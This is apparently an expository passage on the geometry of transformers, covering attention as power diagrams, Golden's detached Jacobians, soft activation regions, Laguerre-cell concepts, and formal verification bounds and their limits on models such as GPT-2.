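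If the keys are fixed and only the query varies, attention selects key $j$ wherever $\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j \ge \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_l$ for every other key $l$. These inequalities are linear in $\mathbf{q}$, so each key is selected on a convex cell. If the values are also fixed, the attention output on key $j$'s cell is the constant vector $\mathbf{v}_j$.

The cells form a power diagram, a generalization of the Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point to its nearest site. A power diagram subtracts a weight from each squared distance before comparing them. With the squared length of each key as its weight,

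$$\|\mathbf{q} - \mathbf{k}_j\|^2 - \|\mathbf{k}_j\|^2 = \|\mathbf{q}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}_j,$$

so the key with the smallest weighted distance is the one with the highest score. Long keys therefore have an advantage. Take the keys $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The query $(0.6, 0.4)$ is very close to the last key, but its scores are 1.2, 0.8, $-1$ and 0.5, so the first key wins. The last key lies inside the triangle formed by the other three and doesn't win for any query except zero, where all four tie. If all keys have the same length, the weights cancel and the ordinary Voronoi diagram returns.

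A full layer has several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Su and Liu count regions for a model with hard attention, residual connections and ReLU MLPs, but no normalization. They let one token's vector vary and hold the keys from its context fixed. As the number of tokens $N$ grows, the largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

$$N^{\min(H,\, d-1)\,L},$$

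where $H$ is the number of heads in each block, $d$ is the length of a token's vector, and $L$ is the number of blocks. All of these, and the width of the MLPs, stay fixed as $N$ grows.

Each head picks one of $N$ winners, so $H$ heads allow up to $N^H$ combinations. The scores have no constant term, so multiplying the token's vector by a positive number never changes a winner. Only the vector's direction matters, and directions in $d$ dimensions have $d - 1$ degrees of freedom, which limits the exponent in the formula. Each further block can divide every existing region again. The proof that a model can reach this rate uses folding, as for ReLU networks. The upper limit needs a technical assumption that a later boundary never covers a whole region.

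GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of 12 heads, so for a model of that shape the formula's value grows by a factor of $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, each time the prompt doubles in length. An evaluator can't list these regions either.

Hard attention also differs from a ReLU network at region boundaries, because its output jumps when the highest-scoring position changes. The error bound for neighboring regions doesn't apply here, since it relied on their maps agreeing at the shared boundary.

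### How closely softmax follows

Real models use softmax at a positive temperature, which preserves the order of the scores. Whatever the temperature, the token with the most attention is the one hard attention would select. With fixed keys, an evaluator can therefore use a linear program to prove that a head attends most to a particular token for every query in a polyhedron.

The output is only approximately the same as under hard attention. Suppose the score of token $i$ beats every other score by at least $\delta$, and let $D_i$ be the largest distance between $\mathbf{v}_i$ and any other value. Su and Liu prove that

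$$\big\|\text{output} - \mathbf{v}_i\big\| \le D_i\,(N - 1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

In the standard formula, with scores already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the temperature is 1. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the error bound is about two millionths of $D_i$ at a margin of 20 and about 4.5% of $D_i$ at a margin of 10. At a margin of 5 it is 6.7 times $D_i$, which is uninformative because the output is an average of the values and can't be farther than $D_i$ from $\mathbf{v}_i$. The bound is useful at this length only when the margin exceeds about 6.9, so it doesn't help with a head that spreads its attention over many tokens.

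Where the margin is large, this gives a usable certificate for one head. The queries with a margin of at least $\delta$ form a polyhedron. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ satisfies a linear property with enough room for the error, the head's output satisfies it for every query in the polyhedron.

The larger restriction is that the keys must stay fixed. In a full transformer, both queries and keys depend on the input, so their products are generally quadratic in it and the boundaries curve. For example, suppose each token is a single number, and a token $a$ attends to tokens $b$ and $c$ with scores $ab$ and $ac$. At $(a, b, c) = (3, 1, 0)$ the scores are 3 and 0, and at $(-1, 0, 3)$ they are 0 and $-3$, so $b$ has the higher score at both points. But at the midpoint, $(1, 0.5, 1.5)$, the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so $c$ has the higher score. Checking the two ends of a segment therefore no longer proves that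 the same token has the highest score everywhere between them.

Language models come closest to having fixed keys when only the last token changes. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so their keys and values stay the same in every block. But the last token also attends to itself, and that score is still quadratic.

### An exact matrix for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, keeps the real model and gives up the region. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear part of many language models is a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that also depends on the input. In Swish, the factor is $\sigma(x)$. In normalization it is one divided by the vector's size, and in attention it is the set of weights. Golden runs the model on a prompt, holds all these factors at the values they took, and computes the Jacobian of what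 remains. The result is the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix $J_i$ for each token, and the model's output vector is

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i J_i\, \mathbf{x}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. No constant term appears because these models have no biases.

Golden applied this to several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. The typical error was about one millionth of the output's variation with 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth with 16-bit arithmetic. The matrices depended mostly on a few directions. When Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main output directions of its matrices corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin".

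In a ReLU network without biases, the detached Jacobian is the matrix $W$ of the input's region, and it stays correct until the input leaves that region. For a transformer, as Golden points out, the detached Jacobian is correct only at the prompt that produced it. "Locally linear" in the title therefore doesn't mean linear in a neighborhood.

Swish at $x = 2$ shows the difference. The frozen factor is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the detached map is $0.881x$.

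| | Output at $x = 2$ | Output at $x = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | 1.762 | 2.858 |
| Detached map, $0.881x$ | 1.762 | 2.642 |
| Tangent line at $x = 2$ | 1.762 | 2.852 |

The detached map reproduces the output at 2 without a constant term. The ordinary tangent line needs a constant term but predicts the output at 3 much better. An evaluator who wants to know how the output changes near a prompt would therefore do better with the ordinary Jacobian.

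Matching one output is a weak test, because for any nonzero input $\mathbf{x}$ and any output $\mathbf{y}$, the matrix $\mathbf{y}\mathbf{x}^\top / \|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ maps $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{y}$ and contains no information about the model beyond that output. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own factors, and the method can break the computation down block by block.

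Two different prompts are unlikely to share a detached Jacobian through matching factors. Requiring a factor of 1 from a ReLU neuron leaves a half-space of inputs, but requiring a factor of 0.881 from a Swish neuron leaves only the inputs whose pre-activation is exactly 2, which form a surface with no volume. Each further neuron usually removes another dimension, so a few neurons per input coordinate would be more than enough to leave a single point. To apply a result from one prompt to another, an evaluator therefore has to bound how much the factors change between them.

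### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, treat smooth activations as uncertain versions of piecewise linear ones. A ReLU neuron chooses between two affine maps, $0$ and $x$. Swish mixes them:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = \sigma(x) \cdot x + \big(1 - \sigma(x)\big) \cdot 0.$$

At $x = 2$, the neuron is 88% on. Multiplying $x$ by a large constant inside $\sigma$ makes the transition between off and on sharper, and in the limit the function becomes ReLU.

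This picture is exact for a network with one hidden layer of Swish neurons. If we treat each neuron as independently on with probability $\sigma(z_j)$, where $z_j$ is its pre-activation, the network's output is the average of the affine maps for all $2^N$ on/off patterns of its $N$ neurons, weighted by each pattern's probability.

An input then belongs to every region to some degree, and in wide layers each degree is tiny. If 10,000 neurons each have a 99% probability of being in their more likely state, the most likely pattern has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. Two inputs with the same most likely pattern may still go through similar maps, but that pattern contributes almost nothing to the average. Black and colleagues' clusters of GPT2-small patterns were therefore evidence of similarity, but they did not correspond to exact regions.

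An evaluator could also replace every Swish with ReLU, find exact regions in the new network, and account for the error. The two functions never differ by more than 0.28. This difference is small relative to a pre-activation of 50 but not to a pre-activation of 1, and later layers can magnify it.

### Laguerre cells and concepts

Ma and Wolfinger use power diagrams, which they call Laguerre–Voronoi diagrams, to interpret a language model's internal vectors. They start at the unembedding layer, where the final vector $\mathbf{h}$ gives token $j$ the score $\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j$. Because the scores are linear in $\mathbf{h}$ up to a constant, the vectors for which token $j$ scores highest form a convex cell. The cells make up a power diagram with centers $\mathbf{w}_j / 2$ and weights $b_j + \|\mathbf{w}_j\|^2 / 4$.

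This part is exact for real models because the unembedding layer is affine. If two final vectors give the same top token, so does every vector on the segment between them. Croce and colleagues divided a linear region by predicted class in the same way, and here the classes are tokens. But this division covers only the last step, so two prompts in the same cell get the same top token, possibly after very different computations.

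Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells and a category, such as "pet", as a union of cells. They tested the idea by training linear classifiers to separate animal words from plant words. For Phi-2, a representation based on cells had an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 12.1% and 14.5% for two earlier definitions of a concept. For Gemma-2-2B, one of the earlier definitions had a lower error rate than the cells, 8.7% compared with 10.8%. The standard deviations were between 2 and 6 percentage points, so I wouldn't conclude much from these differences.

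Extending the cells to earlier layers requires regions in those layers. For smooth activations, the extension relies on a theorem that some ReLU network approximates each activation function to within a chosen error. But it requires the error to be small only on a dataset, which doesn't limit the error on new prompts or between the points in the dataset.

They split attention into what a token would receive if it attended only to itself, which is linear, and what it receives from other tokens. They treat the second part as "transport", a displacement that can move the vector into a different region. Their Geometric Lens reads a vector at a given layer by running the rest of the model with each token attending only to itself, then checking which token's cell the result lands in.

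They tried it on prompts designed to mislead, such as one that describes a world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks which city the Louvre is in. Most models named one of the two irrelevant cities over 90% of the time. The right answers for the three sets of prompts were Paris, London and Berlin. Phi-2 was right at most 1% of the time, while the lens at layer 20 gave the right city in 56%, 31% and 49% of cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lens was right in 13%, 28% and 36% of cases, and the model in at most 2%.

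The lens therefore recovers information that doesn't reach the final answer. But an evaluator can't use it to predict the model's output, because the real model keeps attending to other tokens in the later layers. In these tests, the region's label was useful because it differed from the model's answer.

### Bounding the curved parts

Verifiers bound the model's output over a chosen set of inputs with two affine functions, one from below and one from above. The model itself doesn't have to be affine on that set.

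If the chosen set lies inside one activation region of a ReLU network, the two functions can coincide, and both then equal the network's affine map on that region. For a real-analytic transformer, they never coincide on a set with any volume, because that would make the model affine there. What matters then is how small a verifier can make the gap between them.

Tracking each number's smallest and largest value separately is fast but gives loose bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the example of two inputs between $-1$ and $1$. Their sum and their difference each lie between $-2$ and $2$, so adding those two ranges gives $-4$ to $4$. But the sum plus the difference equals twice the first input, so it lies between $-2$ and $2$. The method CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, avoids this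 by keeping each bound as an affine function of the original input.

For a smooth activation, CROWN needs one line above the curve and one below it. Between 0 and 2, Swish curves upward, so the straight line joining its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below. With the tangent at 1, the gap between the two lines is at most 0.197. Splitting the interval at 1 and drawing new lines in each half reduces the largest gap to 0.059. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which uses splits like these to extend branch and bound to GELU, sigmoid and other smooth functions. Each split tightens the bounds on a smooth function but never makes them exact, whereas a single split at zero is enough for a ReLU.

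Products of queries and keys need planes instead of lines. Suppose a query entry $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and a key entry $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Neither $q - q_L$ nor $k_U - k$ can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives

$$qk \le k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U.$$

Starting from $(q_U - q)(k - k_L) \ge 0$ gives a second upper bound. The smaller of the two bounds, $u_1$ and $u_2$, is tighter than either but isn't affine. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) writes it as $u_1 - \max(0, u_1 - u_2)$, which contains a ReLU that verifiers already have good ways to bound. Bounding it gives a weighted average of the two planes, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to tighten the bound on the final output. In six-layer transformers, this method proved robustness for changes up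 to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could handle.

Softmax is harder to bound because its weights depend on one another. Suppose a head attends to three tokens and each score lies between 0 and 1. The verifier must compute the smallest possible value of $0 \cdot w_1 + 1 \cdot w_2 + 2 \cdot w_3$.

| What the verifier uses | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| The range of each weight separately | 0.466 |
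| The same ranges, and the fact that the weights sum to 1 | 0.579 |
| The exact minimum over the score ranges | 0.636 |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, compute the last of these efficiently. The objective is monotonic in each score when the others are fixed, so the minimum occurs with every score at an end of its range, which leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens. They prove that the minimum puts the tokens with the smallest coefficients at their highest scores and the rest at their lowest, so the verifier needs to check only $K + 1$ combinations after sorting the coefficients. In the example, the minimum occurs with the first score at 1 and the others at 0.

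On small image classifiers that distinguish 0s from 1s, this raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify from 20.3% to 77.8% when each pixel could change by 0.03. With all ten digits and a change of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. No method can do better from the score ranges alone, so any improvement has to use information that the ranges don't contain, such as which scores rise together.

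### The largest transformers verified by 2026

These techniques still work only on small models, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as being "at a very early stage".

| Work | Largest transformer | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One block | Every pixel |
| Ladner and colleagues | About 70,000 parameters | Every pixel |
| Liu and colleagues | Six layers of width 512 | One word's embedding |

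Some of these models are also simpler than ordinary transformers. Liu and colleagues' standard models use ReLU, and their normalization subtracts the mean without dividing by the vector's size, which makes it affine. They also verified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model.

Parameter counts can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. Kaulen and colleagues list a 2025 competition benchmark for image generation that includes vision transformers and has networks of up to 68 million parameters. But its properties involve only five input numbers, so the verifier has a much smaller input space to check than it would with a prompt's embeddings.

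The largest language models in this work are versions of GPT-2. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of inputs with polynomials, which can exactly represent the product of a query and a key when no normalization step comes before it. The paper mostly certifies statements about attention, such as which token a head attends to most. Its method ran end to end on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). On GPT-2 medium (355 million), it certified 41.1% of cases, while sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

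Their results for the first layer rest on proved bounds. For deeper layers, they approximate the preceding layers by an affine function and need a bound on the error. They have a formula that guarantees one, but they use a tighter estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but the sampled estimate could still be too small for an untested input, so I wouldn't call these deeper results certificates in the strict sense.

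Such proofs can reveal differences between attention heads that interpretability researchers had given the same label. Two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small had been labeled "duplicate-token" heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts, allowing every embedding entry to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts, but could prove this for the other head on only one. They say that inspecting single inputs can't reveal this difference, although the second head had shown the expected pattern on only 36 of the unaltered prompts.

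Memory also limits the size of models that verifiers can handle. α,β-CROWN normally has to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split them between two GPUs, which halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the weights left the bounds unchanged and saved 34% to 39% of the memory on wide fully connected networks. They didn't test transformers.

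Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that researchers offer other kinds of guarantee for full-size language models. Some cover a filter around the model, some give statistical bounds over a distribution of prompts, and some enforce rules on an agent's actions as it runs. None proves how the network itself behaves in the worst case.

The sets in these proofs are also small compared with the distance between prompts. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 in each embedding entry amount to 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest prompt with one token swapped. A certificate for such a set therefore covers only one real prompt, since no text produces the other vectors in the set.

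They also tried sets that contain several real sentences. For the small model BERT-tiny, each set consisted of every weighted average of the embeddings of five paraphrases. One first-layer head provably kept its main target in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the group of paraphrases, and the other in 0% to 57%. Each set covers more than one real input, but all five sentences were already known, and a sixth paraphrase would normally fall outside the set.
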